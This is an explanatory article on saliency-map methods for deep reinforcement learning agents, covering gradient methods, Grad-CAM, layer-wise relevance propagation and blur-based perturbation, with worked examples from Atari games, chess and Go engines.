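# Saliency methods for deep reinforcement learning agents in Atari, chess and Go

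## Game-playing agents and what a saliency map of one shows

A saliency map of a game-playing agent is an image, laid over the screen or board, that scores each pixel, object or piece by its influence on something the agent computes. Computer vision researchers first made such maps for image classifiers, which are programs that label photographs. Others later applied them to agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, where, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they have served mainly as an exploratory tool. An agent is a program that observes a game and chooses what to do. In reinforcement learning, it plays many times, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that it earns more reward, in the form of points or wins. The learning is "deep" when the adjustable part is a neural network with many layers. The agents discussed here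 play chess, Go or video games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s.

### The vocabulary, on one frame of Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. Suppose the ball is flying towards the agent's paddle, which is too low to meet it. The state, s, is the information the agent uses to choose a move, here the current screen and usually a few screens before it. The actions, a, are joystick moves such as up, down and stay. The reward, r, is the change in the score after each step, which is +1 when the opponent misses, −1 when the agent misses, and 0 otherwise.

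Training aims at the return, which adds up all later rewards and discounts each by a factor γ for every step of delay:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017), the study that made saliency maps popular for these games, set γ to 0.99. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is its rule for choosing actions, for instance up with probability 0.9 and the other two moves with 0.05 each. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from this frame if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it makes move a now and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage of the move is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). With the ball about to pass the paddle, Q(s,up) is well above Q(s,down). If the ball had just bounced off the paddle instead, the Q-values would be close together because the next move would hardly matter,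 but V(s) could still be high or low.

### Agents that estimate values and agents that output a policy

A value-based agent learns Q-values and uses them to choose its moves. The standard example is the deep Q-network (DQN). In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven Atari games using only pixels and the score. Their program converts each 210 × 160 colour frame to an 84 × 84 greyscale image and stacks the last four as input to the network, which returns one Q-value for each valid action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game). A DQN has no separate policy output; it takes the action with the largest Q-value, apart from an occasional random move during training. Each update moves Q(s,a) towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), which is the reward just received plus the network's own estimate, discounted by γ, of the best it can do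 from the next state s′. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still includes code for a Q-network with the same four-frame input.

Policy-based agents output the policy directly. In A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, typically gave one network two outputs on top of shared layers. One output, the actor, is the policy. The other, the critic, is the single number V(s). Just before the actor's output the network holds a raw score for each action, the logit z, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

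π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Training makes an action more likely when the return was better than the critic predicted, and less likely when it was worse. "Asynchronous" refers to the many copies of the agent that play in parallel and update the shared weights without waiting for one another. A2C is the same method with the copies synchronized. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), reuses each batch of play for several updates. To limit how far those updates change the policy, it removes any incentive to push the ratio between an action's new and old probability outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. *A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) showed that the two algorithms produce exactly the same models when their other settings match. All three methods provide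 logits and a value that a saliency map can explain.

### Motion and memory

A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, as Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*. One remedy is to give the network a stack of four frames, so that it can infer movement from the change in the ball's position (*Learning to Play*, 2026). The other is to give the network memory. Hausknecht and Stone fed their network one frame at a time and replaced one of its layers with an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. Averaged over nine Atari games, their network did about as well as a DQN with four frames.

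Both remedies complicate a saliency map. With stacked frames, every pixel position gets four scores, one per frame, and researchers have to combine them or select among them to draw a single map. With a recurrent agent, the move depends partly on information that is no longer on the screen. Greydanus and colleagues used recurrent agents and made their maps by altering only the current frame. If the ball stays dark on such a map, the policy depends little on the ball's pixels in that frame, but it may still depend heavily on where the ball was a moment earlier. They tested memory separately by shrinking the LSTM's vector by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout it changed most just before the ball met the paddle, though they add that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

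### Chess and Go engines

A strong board-game engine adds search to the network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, whose network takes a position s and returns a probability for each move, p, and a value, v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Monte Carlo tree search calls this network repeatedly. Each pass starts at the current position and follows moves down a growing tree, favouring moves with a high probability from the network, a high average value in earlier passes and few visits so far. The network evaluates the position at the end of the pass, and the search adds that value to the averages for the moves that led there. After many passes, the engine uses the visit counts to choose its move. The same counts serve as the training target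 for p, so p predicts which moves the search will prefer.

The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat scored positions using features designed by people. It searched with alpha-beta, a method that discards lines provably worse than one already found, and examined 70 million positions per second to AlphaZero's 80 thousand. An engine like this has no neural network to inspect, so a saliency map of it has to be made by changing the board and running the engine again.

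A saliency map of an agent's network explains the policy p or the value v at one position, but the agent's move may depend more on positions several moves deeper. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) gives an example from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. The engine's policy gives a 60.69% probability to a knight move to f7 and 15.96% to a queen move that begins a forced mate. After a search of only 15 nodes (positions in the tree), the engine rates the queen move a certain win. A saliency map of the policy's first choice would explain the knight move, which the engine has no reason to play.

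Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 chess puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong on its own, even though the solution appears in one of its middle layers. They then tested the full engine on these puzzles. With one node, the engine plays the network's top move, so by construction it solves none of them. It finds the right first move in 53.7% of them with 8 nodes, 92.0% with 128 and 99.1% with 2,048. In the larger searches, a saliency map of the network's top move therefore nearly always explains a move the engine rejects. On 23,601 other puzzles, which the network solves unaided, search changed almost nothing, so the map explains the move the engine plays, but it still omits any support the search added for that move.

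Some recent chess programs avoid the problem by dropping search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes networks that play at up to human master strength from a single pass, or nearly so. When a program plays its policy's top move after one pass, the network alone chooses the move.

### Choosing the output to explain

A saliency map of a game-playing agent shows which parts of the input mattered for a particular quantity. An agent has several quantities that a map could explain, so interpreting the map requires knowing which one was chosen.

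| Output behind the map | Question the map answers |
|---|---|
| V(s) | What makes this situation look good or bad? |
| All the logits together | What would alter the policy's raw scores, for any action? |
| Q(s,a), or the logit of the chosen action | What raises or lowers the estimate for this move? |
| Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) | Why this move and not that one? |

Saliency maps of the same agent can differ widely depending on which quantity they explain. In an invented Pong example, the Q-values are 0.6 for up, 0.2 for stay and 0.1 for down, and hiding the opponent's paddle lowers all three by 0.3, so the agent still moves up. The paddle is marked strongly in a map of Q(s,up) and in a map of the value. It is blank in a map of up against down, because the gap between those two Q-values stays at 0.5.

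Logits have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Greydanus and colleagues score a region by half the squared distance between the logits before and after they disturb it. If disturbing a region adds 0.3 to each of three logits, the score is ½ × 3 × 0.09 = 0.135, but the softmax probabilities don't change because a constant added to every logit cancels. A "policy" map can therefore highlight a region that doesn't affect the policy. They chose logits for convenience, because the resulting pictures were sharper than those made with probabilities.

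The disagreement shows up in real agents too. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a Q-network whose upper layers split into one stream for the value and one for the advantages, and recombine as

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − (average of A over all actions)

Wang and colleagues drew a saliency map for each stream on the racing game Enduro. The value map marked the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map marked very little when the road ahead was empty, but when a car was directly in front, it marked the car. Both maps came from the same network and the same frame. (The formula makes the value stream equal to the average Q-value over all actions, which is not quite V as defined above. Wang and colleagues accepted this difference because it made training more stable.) Greydanus and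 colleagues likewise found that the regions that matter to an actor and to its critic are generally "very different". In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, the trained actor's map centred on the ball and paddle, and the critic's on the upper left corner of the wall.

The policy and value outputs can favour different moves. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of the puzzles Leela's network gets wrong, its value output is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the policy's top-ranked move. Anyone who publishes a saliency map of such a position therefore has to say which output it was computed for.

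### Five ways to compute a map, and a shared hazard

Several kinds of method can assign the scores once there is an output to explain. Gradient methods compute how fast the output would change with a tiny change in each pixel; the Enduro maps are of this type. Relevance propagation starts from the output's score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it at each step among the units that contributed, until it reaches the pixels. Perturbation methods change part of the input, by blurring a patch of screen or removing a piece, and measure how much the output changes. Shapley values, from game theory, average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. Attention layers build the map into the agent. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) added a module that weights regions of the screen as part of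 computing the move, and these weights also serve as the map.

Any method that alters the input risks producing one unlike anything the network was trained on. Such an input is called off-manifold, because the real screens of a game are pictured as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrangements. Replacing part of a photograph with a grey square adds new edges and a new colour, and Greydanus and colleagues remark that this might make a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. In Pong with four stacked frames, erasing the ball from only the newest frame makes it vanish in mid-flight. In chess, removing the white king produces a board that occurs in no game. The network still returns outputs for such inputs, but nothing in its training made those outputs meaningful, so a large change in the output may reflect either the missing ball or the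 strangeness of the picture. Gradients are open to a similar objection, since a step along the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images.

### What agents have that image classifiers lack

During training, an image classifier gets feedback on every answer, but an agent often doesn't get it for every action. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023), a review of 189 studies, gives this as the reason that methods designed for classifiers leave part of an agent's behaviour unexplained. An agent's decisions have both short-term and long-term consequences, and the reward may come much later. In Atari games the delay can be thousands of steps. A saliency map of Breakout may highlight a brick in the corner because of a bounce that will happen many frames later, but the map doesn't show the bounce. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts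 explanations by whether they address a whole policy, a sequence of play or a single action. A saliency map of one frame belongs in the last category, so a claim about strategy needs further evidence.

There is also no known correct answer to compare an agent's saliency map with. When a classifier labels a photograph "robin", anyone can see whether the bright part of the map is the bird, but the score in Pong doesn't show which pixels should matter, and intuition is an unreliable guide. One of Greydanus and colleagues' agents beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, yet its map stayed almost entirely on its own paddle while the ball approached. They took this as a sign that the agent had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent. Alternatively, the LSTM may already have stored the ball's path, so that blurring the ball in one frame made little difference.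 The map alone can't show which explanation is right. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed claims of this sort and found that few were backed by any experiment.

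## Tracing an output back through the network: gradients and relevance propagation

Gradient methods and relevance propagation run backwards through the network, from the chosen output to the pixels. Training uses the same kind of backward pass to adjust the weights, so most of these saliency maps take little more computation than one training step on one frame, whereas altering the screen patch by patch takes hundreds of forward passes. These methods require access to the network's weights.

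### The Jacobian map

The plainest backward pass gives the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. Together these derivatives form the Jacobian, and their absolute sizes form the map:

S_i = |∂y/∂x_i|

Here y is the chosen output and x_i is the brightness of pixel i. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises a Q-value by 0.02, the pixel scores 2. It also scores 2 if the Q-value falls by 0.02, because the map uses the absolute value of the gradient.

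The Enduro maps by Wang and colleagues are of this kind, with one showing |∇V(s)| and the other showing |∇A(s,a)| for the action with the largest advantage. The same paper also reports results for Seaquest, a submarine game, using an agent trained with a variant of DQN. The Q-values of the agent's best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. Separating the two maps seems useful in such a game because a map of one Q-value is likely to show mostly what affects the value of the situation, and very little about why the agent prefers one move to another.

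In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) built Jacobian maps into a tool for browsing the states a DQN visits. The tool plots 120,000 game states as points, placing states close together when the network's last hidden layer responds to them similarly, and clicking a point shows its frame and map. In Seaquest, the player shoots enemies and collects divers, earning a bonus for bringing six divers to the surface. Zahavy and colleagues show three frames with a diver in view. In one, the map marks the diver and the agent shoots at it; in another, the map marks both a diver and an enemy; in the third, it misses the diver. They concluded that the agent didn't understand what divers are for and sometimes mistook them for enemies. The agent never collected more than two divers, and its value estimate didn't rise when one was available, which supports the first part of that conclusion.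 The claim that it mistook divers for enemies depends on the shot, because an unsigned map marks a diver the same way whether the network treats it as a threat or a reward.

Zahavy and colleagues' maps also marked the digits of the score in several games. Reliance on those digits might explain why the best Breakout agents of the time stalled at around 450 points. Each of the game's two screens of bricks is worth 448 points, and the second differs from the first only in the score displayed, so a network that relied on the score might not recognize the new wall as a familiar one. They proposed training an agent without the score pixels but didn't report doing so.

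### Why a large derivative need not mean a large contribution

A derivative measures how the output would change, not what produced it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector. The detector's gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car, while a user usually wants to know what makes it a car at all.

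An input's derivative can differ greatly from its contribution to the output, as two invented examples show. Let y = 5x₁ + x₂, where x₁ = 0 is a black pixel beside the ball and x₂ = 1 is a pixel of the ball. The ball pixel contributes the whole output of 1, but the black pixel has the larger derivative (5, compared with 1). The derivative can also miss an input that matters when the output has saturated. If y = min(x, 1) and x = 3, the derivative is 0, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

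Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value corrects the first example, giving 0 for the black pixel and 1 for the ball. Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Montavon and colleagues note that if such a network has no bias terms, these products add up exactly to the output. Multiplying by the pixel's value doesn't help with saturation, where the derivative is still zero.

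The change that a gradient describes may also have no physical meaning, as Greydanus and colleagues argue. In Pong, the ball can move, but nothing in the game slightly brightens a single pixel next to it.

### What the refinements change

**Guided backpropagation** changes the backward pass at each ReLU. An ordinary backward pass already blocks the signal at units that were off in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also sets negative signals to zero, so only signals that favour a unit's activation reach earlier layers. The resulting saliency maps are cleaner, but their values are no longer the derivatives of the output.

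**SmoothGrad** changes the input rather than the backward pass. It makes many copies of the frame with random noise added, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Averaging tends to cancel features that appear by chance in a single map. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which tracks what Atari agents rely on as they train, uses SmoothGrad as one of the checks on its main method.

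**Integrated gradients** replaces the derivative at one point with its average along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, often a black screen, to the real frame x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂y/∂x_i between x′ and x)

In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 = 1, the correct contribution. The scores of all pixels add up to y(x) − y(x′). The method needs gradients at many points, so it takes more computation than multiplying a single gradient by an activation, as *GRAIL* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes. With a black baseline in Atari, a pixel that is black in the real frame always scores zero, even if the emptiness of that spot matters. The intermediate points are also dimmed screens that the agent never saw in training.

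**Grad-CAM** stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, before it reaches the pixels. Such a layer holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each recording where on the screen one learned pattern occurs. For each feature map Aᵏ, Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the output over all grid positions to get a weight:

α_k = average over i, j of ∂y/∂Aᵏ_ij

It then adds up the feature maps in proportion to their weights, keeps the positive part, and enlarges the result to the size of the screen:

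L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k Aᵏ)

The enlarged map is coarse. In the standard DQN with three convolutional layers, an 84 × 84 frame shrinks to a 20 × 20 grid after the first layer and a 7 × 7 grid after the last. Each cell of the last grid covers 12 × 12 pixels when enlarged, an area much larger than the ball in Pong.

### Grad-CAM on an actor-critic agent

In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019) adapted Grad-CAM to A3C. They used the actor's logit for the chosen action as y, ignored the critic, and replaced the final ReLU with a smoother function that doesn't cut negative values off at zero. For Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, they compared a fully trained agent (at least 40 million frames) with one stopped early, at 500,000 frames in Pong and 20 million in BeamRider. One of the researchers played an episode of each game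 by hand, and both agents evaluated frames from it, so that the frames wouldn't favour either agent's style of play.

In Pong, the early agent's saliency map highlighted the ball in several frames as the agent moved up to meet it. The fully trained agent, which averaged the maximum score of 21, won each point with a single shot that bounced off the wall, then withdrew to the lower right corner. Weitkamp and colleagues inferred that it was mostly exploiting this routine, which anyone watching the game can see without a map, and not reacting to the ball.

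In BeamRider, the player has three torpedoes, meant chiefly for the boss at the end of each sector, but both agents fired all of them at the start. On frames where the human player had deliberately saved them, the fully trained agent's map centred on the three torpedo icons in the corner of the screen, even when its chosen action wouldn't fire one. It chose a torpedo-firing action in 219 of 300 frames. Weitkamp and colleagues concluded that it hadn't learned to use torpedoes properly. Its play supports that conclusion, but the map is harder to interpret. An agent that fires all its torpedoes at the start has seen few frames with three left and enemies closing in, so its response there may be unusual. And if the icons raised every logit equally, they would be highlighted in the map of any action without affecting the choice.

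In Seaquest, the agent let its oxygen run out and died, and the Grad-CAM map showed no strong response on the oxygen bar. Weitkamp and colleagues suggest that the agent had never connected the bar with the end of the game. However, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, found that Grad-CAM failed to show Seaquest's oxygen bar, while guided backpropagation highlighted it in the value stream of an agent that had never learned to surface. The lack of a response on the bar in a Grad-CAM map may therefore reflect a limitation of the method rather than what the agent has learned.

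### Six gradient methods compared by eye

Rosynski and colleagues trained four kinds of agent, two based on Q-values and two on A3C, and applied six methods to them in Breakout and Seaquest. The methods were the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM (the product of the previous two), and two new variants. The more successful new variant, G1Grad-CAM, is Grad-CAM computed with guided gradients. They judged the results by watching videos of the maps, and called a highlight stable if it appeared in most frames.

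Guided backpropagation did best by that standard, consistently marking nearly every important object. The plain gradient was too noisy to be very useful. Grad-CAM worked best on the first convolutional layer and placed objects less precisely on higher layers, as expected from their smaller grids. It also often produced inverted maps, with the background bright and the objects dark. Guided Grad-CAM was unstable because it multiplies the Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation, and an inverted map erased the objects.

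The maps were most useful for finding programming errors. One Seaquest agent with a dueling network scored 3,000 to 3,500 points, about what Rosynski and colleagues expected of a similar design, so nothing seemed wrong from the score. Guided backpropagation showed strong but chaotic gradients in the value stream, which the team traced to a wrongly connected layer and a faulty merging of the streams. G1Grad-CAM helped early in training. It picked out objects in Seaquest after 325 episodes, when the agent still chose most of its actions at random, whereas learning was visible in the rewards only after about 1,500.

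Grad-CAM starts from the score of one particular action, so Rosynski and colleagues expected it to highlight the fish an agent was about to shoot or avoid. But in their experiments, no method's maps showed which objects had determined the action. The maps showed only which objects the network had learned to detect.

Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and reported that guided backpropagation then partly reconstructed the image, much as an edge detector would, instead of showing what the model had learned. Rosynski and colleagues say this doesn't seem to apply to game-playing agents, because their maps differed between well-trained and poorly trained ones. But they didn't run the test with random weights, so the objection still stands. They also compare the pattern around objects, positive gradients ringed by negative ones,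 to a Laplacian filter, a standard tool for finding edges, which lends the objection some support.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output value among the inputs, whereas a gradient describes how the output would change if the inputs changed slightly. Montavon and colleagues compare LRP to an electrical circuit, where all the current that enters a junction must leave it. The procedure has four steps.

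1. Run the network forwards and store the activation a_j of every neuron.
2. Give the chosen output a relevance equal to its value, for instance a Q-value of 8.
3. At each neuron k, divide its relevance R_k among the neurons j that feed it, so that the shares add up to R_k.
4. Add up the shares each lower neuron receives from all the neurons above it, and repeat until the relevance reaches the pixels.

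Because step 3 conserves relevance at every neuron, the pixel scores add up to the output:

Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_k R_k = f(x)

Conservation doesn't settle how to divide the shares. A common choice is the alpha-beta rule, which treats inputs that excite a neuron separately from those that inhibit it. Write z_jk = a_j w_jk for the contribution of neuron j to neuron k, where w_jk is the weight of the connection, and let z⁺ and z⁻ be its positive and negative parts. Then

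R_j = Σ_k (α z⁺_jk / Σ_j z⁺_jk − β z⁻_jk / Σ_j z⁻_jk) R_k, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Suppose a neuron has relevance 8 and its inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two inputs with positive contributions split 2 × 8 = 16 in the ratio 3 to 1 and get 12 and 4. The input with the negative contribution gets −1 × 8 = −8, so the total is 12 + 4 − 8 = 8. With α = 1 and β = 0, the inputs get 6, 2 and 0, which also total 8. Both divisions satisfy the conservation rule, so a correct total is no evidence that a map has credited the right pixels.

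LRP maps are less prone than gradient maps to flicker between consecutive game frames that are nearly alike and on which the agent's estimate hardly changes. Montavon and colleagues use the function max(x₁, x₂), built from ReLUs, as a test. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2.9, the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the two values swap abruptly as soon as x₂ overtakes x₁. With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP assigns 1.55 to x₁ and 1.45 to x₂, and these shares change smoothly with the inputs.

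Montavon and colleagues warn that LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons in fully connected layers, where every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. In *Enhancing explainability of deep reinforcement learning through selective layer-wise relevance propagation*, Huber, Schiller and André (2019) made the maps of Atari agents sparser by passing relevance in the convolutional layers only to the neuron that contributes most. In the example above, the input contributing 3 would receive all 8 units and the others nothing. This preserves the total and makes the map easier to read, but the map omits inputs that contributed almost as much.

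### Pinball without flippers

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) made the most detailed LRP study of Atari agents in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They trained DQNs on Video Pinball and Breakout, propagated the Q-value of the preferred action back to the screen, and summed the relevance over the four input frames.

Two of their settings affect how to read the maps. They used α = 1 and β = 0, so no region could receive relevance against the preferred action. They also distributed relevance in the lowest layer in proportion to the squared weights alone, because the ordinary rule assigns none to black pixels, whose value is zero. Each filter in that layer covers an 8 × 8 patch, and its weights determine how relevance is distributed within the patch, regardless of the pixel values.

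In Video Pinball the agent scored above human level without using the flippers. It steered the ball by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. The maps followed the stages of play:

- At first, relevance lay on the ball and on a pipe at the top right, which awards an extra ball after four passes.
- During those passes, relevance also appeared on the icons at the bottom of the screen that count them.
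- After the fourth pass, relevance left the icons and moved to a pipe at the top left, where the agent bounced the ball back and forth for points indefinitely.

The flippers received no noticeable relevance at any stage, which agrees with the agent's play. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the map made this evident from one game, while an observer would have had to watch many. They make a stronger claim that the agent tracks its progress by the icons, but nobody altered the icons to see whether it would switch pipes early. They did run such a test on the study's best-known example, an image classifier that recognized horses by a photographer's tag. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car changed the classifier's answer to "horse".

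### How relevance moved during training in Breakout

The trained Breakout agent's relevance map highlighted almost only the ball, and briefly the paddle as the ball came down to it. Later in the game, the map highlighted the edge of the wall, where the agent was digging a tunnel. Once the ball had broken through, the map highlighted the area above the bricks, even while the ball was below them.

To find out when this pattern arose, Lapuschkin and colleagues saved a copy of the network after each of 200 training epochs of 100,000 updates, and repeated the training six times. They showed every copy the same frames, 500 from early and 500 from late in a game played by a fully trained agent. For each object they computed

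r = (relevance on object / relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object)

so that r = 5 means five times the relevance of an average pixel. The ball gained relevance first, before the network could play even passably. The paddle followed a few epochs later. The tunnel, defined as the cleared part of the outermost columns of bricks, began to gain at around epoch 40 to 50 and levelled off at about epoch 80. The order makes sense, because the ball's path predicts the next point directly, while the paddle and the tunnel pay off only later. Using the same frames for every copy makes the curves comparable, but it also means that the early networks were responding to tunnels they had never dug.

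Zahavy and colleagues found evidence of the tunnel strategy without using saliency maps. They grouped a Breakout agent's states by the network's internal activity. States in which the agent was digging the tunnel formed their own clusters, and the value estimate rose until the tunnel was complete.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then varied the network's depth:

| Network | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Relevance on ball and paddle | Relevance on tunnel |
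|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 3 | 2 | Early | Rises from about epoch 40–50 |
| Earlier DQN | 2 | 2 | About 5 epochs later | Rises in two stages, ends higher |
| Small network | 3 | 1 | Very early | Never becomes a focus |

The small network followed the ball but returned it only about three times in four. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers help the network recognize objects sooner, and that the fully connected layers are needed to turn recognition into strategy. The small network's results support the second claim fairly well, because it differs from the standard network only in the missing layer. The evidence for the first claim is weaker, because the earlier DQN also has fewer filters and half as many units in its hidden fully connected layer, so depth may not be the cause.

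The size of the replay memory, the store of past moves from which a DQN draws random batches for training, also mattered. With a memory of 50,000 moves, relevance shifted to the tunnel earlier and more gradually, and reached a lower level. With 5 million, it shifted later but more abruptly, and ended more concentrated than with either 50,000 or the usual 1 million. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute these differences to large memories staying full of clumsy early games for a long time and small ones holding too few examples of advanced play.

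The same agents could also fail to launch the next ball after losing one late in the game. In one recorded case, the agent kept pushing the paddle against the right-hand edge. Nothing on the screen changed, so the network received the same input and chose the same action again. Relevance on the paddle had peaked about ten steps before the deadlock and then fell almost to nothing. Only the random moves that the agent normally makes 10% of the time could free it. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the failure to too little training on screens with few bricks left.

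They also measured how much the choice of action mattered at each moment by dividing the gap between the largest and smallest Q-values by the largest. After two epochs, this ratio fluctuated without a pattern. After 200, it stayed near zero except when a falling ball reached the height at which the paddle had to act. Because LRP divides up the whole Q-value, a map made when the ratio is near zero explains an estimate that is nearly the same for every action. The cloud above the bricks is therefore better evidence of the reward the agent expects than of why it moves left or right.

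Finally, Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the training analysis with gradient maps. These peaked around the ball instead of on it and gave the tunnel no weight at any stage, so they didn't show the change of strategy. Lapuschkin and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer LRP. But the two methods measure different things, and a tunnel could contribute to a Q-value even if small changes in its pixels would barely affect that value. Gradients also don't always miss the tunnel. In Rosynski and colleagues' Breakout agent, even the noisy plain gradient marked the area where the ball would break through. As *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out, the network's true reasons are unknown, so nobody can confirm either map.

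## Blurring pixels and masking objects in Atari games

Perturbation methods need only the network's inputs and outputs, not its weights. They can change the screen in ways a player would notice, such as smudging the ball or removing a ghost. Greydanus and colleagues blur one patch of the screen at a time. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) paint over one object at a time.

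### Blurring one patch

The agents trained by Greydanus and colleagues receive each frame as an 80 × 80 greyscale image I, with brightness from 0 to 1. Testing the region around one pixel takes two more images of the same size. The first is A, a copy of the frame blurred all over by a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The second is a mask M, a round bump over the chosen pixel that fades with the distance d from it:

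M = exp(−d² / 50)

The altered frame I′ mixes the original and the blurred copy in proportion to the mask:

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A

M is 1 at the chosen pixel, so only the blurred copy remains there. M falls to 0.61 five pixels away and to 0.14 ten pixels away.

The network then runs on I′ with the same LSTM memory it had for the real frame. Write z and V for the logits and value on the real frame, and z′ and V′ for those on the altered one. The region gets one score for the actor and one for the critic:

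S_actor = ½ Σ_a (z_a − z′_a)²

S_critic = ½ (V − V′)²

Greydanus and colleagues test every fifth pixel in each direction. This gives a 16 × 16 grid and takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame, compared with 6,400 for testing every pixel. Each run returns both the logits and the value, so the same runs produce both maps. *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a worked example from the Python toolkit xaitk-saliency, computes both maps this way. A video of three 2,000-frame episodes still needs about 1.5 million runs.

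The grid is then enlarged to the size of the screen and laid over it, usually with the actor in blue and the critic in red. The two colours use different scales. In their Breakout notebook, Greydanus and colleagues multiply the actor's scores by 200 and the critic's by 100 before drawing them.

A highlighted area is also wider than the object that causes it. Suppose the output changes in proportion to how much of a tiny ball the blur removes. A patch centred five pixels from the ball removes 61% of it, and because the score is squared, that patch gets 37% of the highest score. The ball appears as a blob about 8 pixels wide, a tenth of the screen's width. When the xaitk-saliency example describes the area around the Breakout ball as important, part of that area may be due to the mask's width.

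Greydanus and colleagues developed the method because Jacobian maps of these agents looked poor, and they explain the improvement by comparing the two. If the change to the frame is δ = M × (A − I) and J is the Jacobian of the logits, then for a small change

S_actor ≈ ½ ‖Jδ‖²

A gradient map scores each pixel separately, while this score adds up the effects of changing many neighbouring pixels, each in the direction a blur would change it. They hypothesize that this restriction makes the maps easier to interpret. But the maps look smooth partly because they are enlarged from a 16 × 16 grid, whatever the network does. The score also depends on the size of δ. A blur changes a high-contrast object more than a faint one, so the high-contrast object can score higher even if the network is no more sensitive to it.

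### A high score with no change in the policy

Because the actor's score uses logits, it also counts changes that don't affect the policy. If blurring a region moves the logits of three actions from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 1), the score is ½ × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, but the probabilities stay at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If blurring another region moves the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1.4, 1.6, 0), the agent's preferred action changes, but the score is only ½ × (0.36 + 0.36) = 0.36. The first region therefore looks about four times as important on the saliency map, even though blurring it has no effect on the policy.

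The general case is simple to write down. Let d_a be the change in the logit of action a, n the number of actions, and m the average change. Then

½ Σ d_a² = ½ n m² + ½ Σ (d_a − m)²

The first term is a shift common to all actions, which doesn't affect the policy, and the second contains everything that does. The score comes entirely from the first term in the first example and entirely from the second term in the second example. Training doesn't directly keep the common shift small, because the actor's objective depends on the logits only through the probabilities. The critic's score doesn't have this problem, since the critic outputs a single number.

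*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) gives evidence that combining all the actions causes problems in practice. Huber and colleagues applied the method to DQNs, using Q-values in place of logits, and ran Adebayo and colleagues' test, which replaces learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer. That layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action, so a faithful map should change a great deal, but the maps changed comparatively little. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action, the maps became far more dependent on the output layer's weights. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, which suggests that the scoring formula was the cause.

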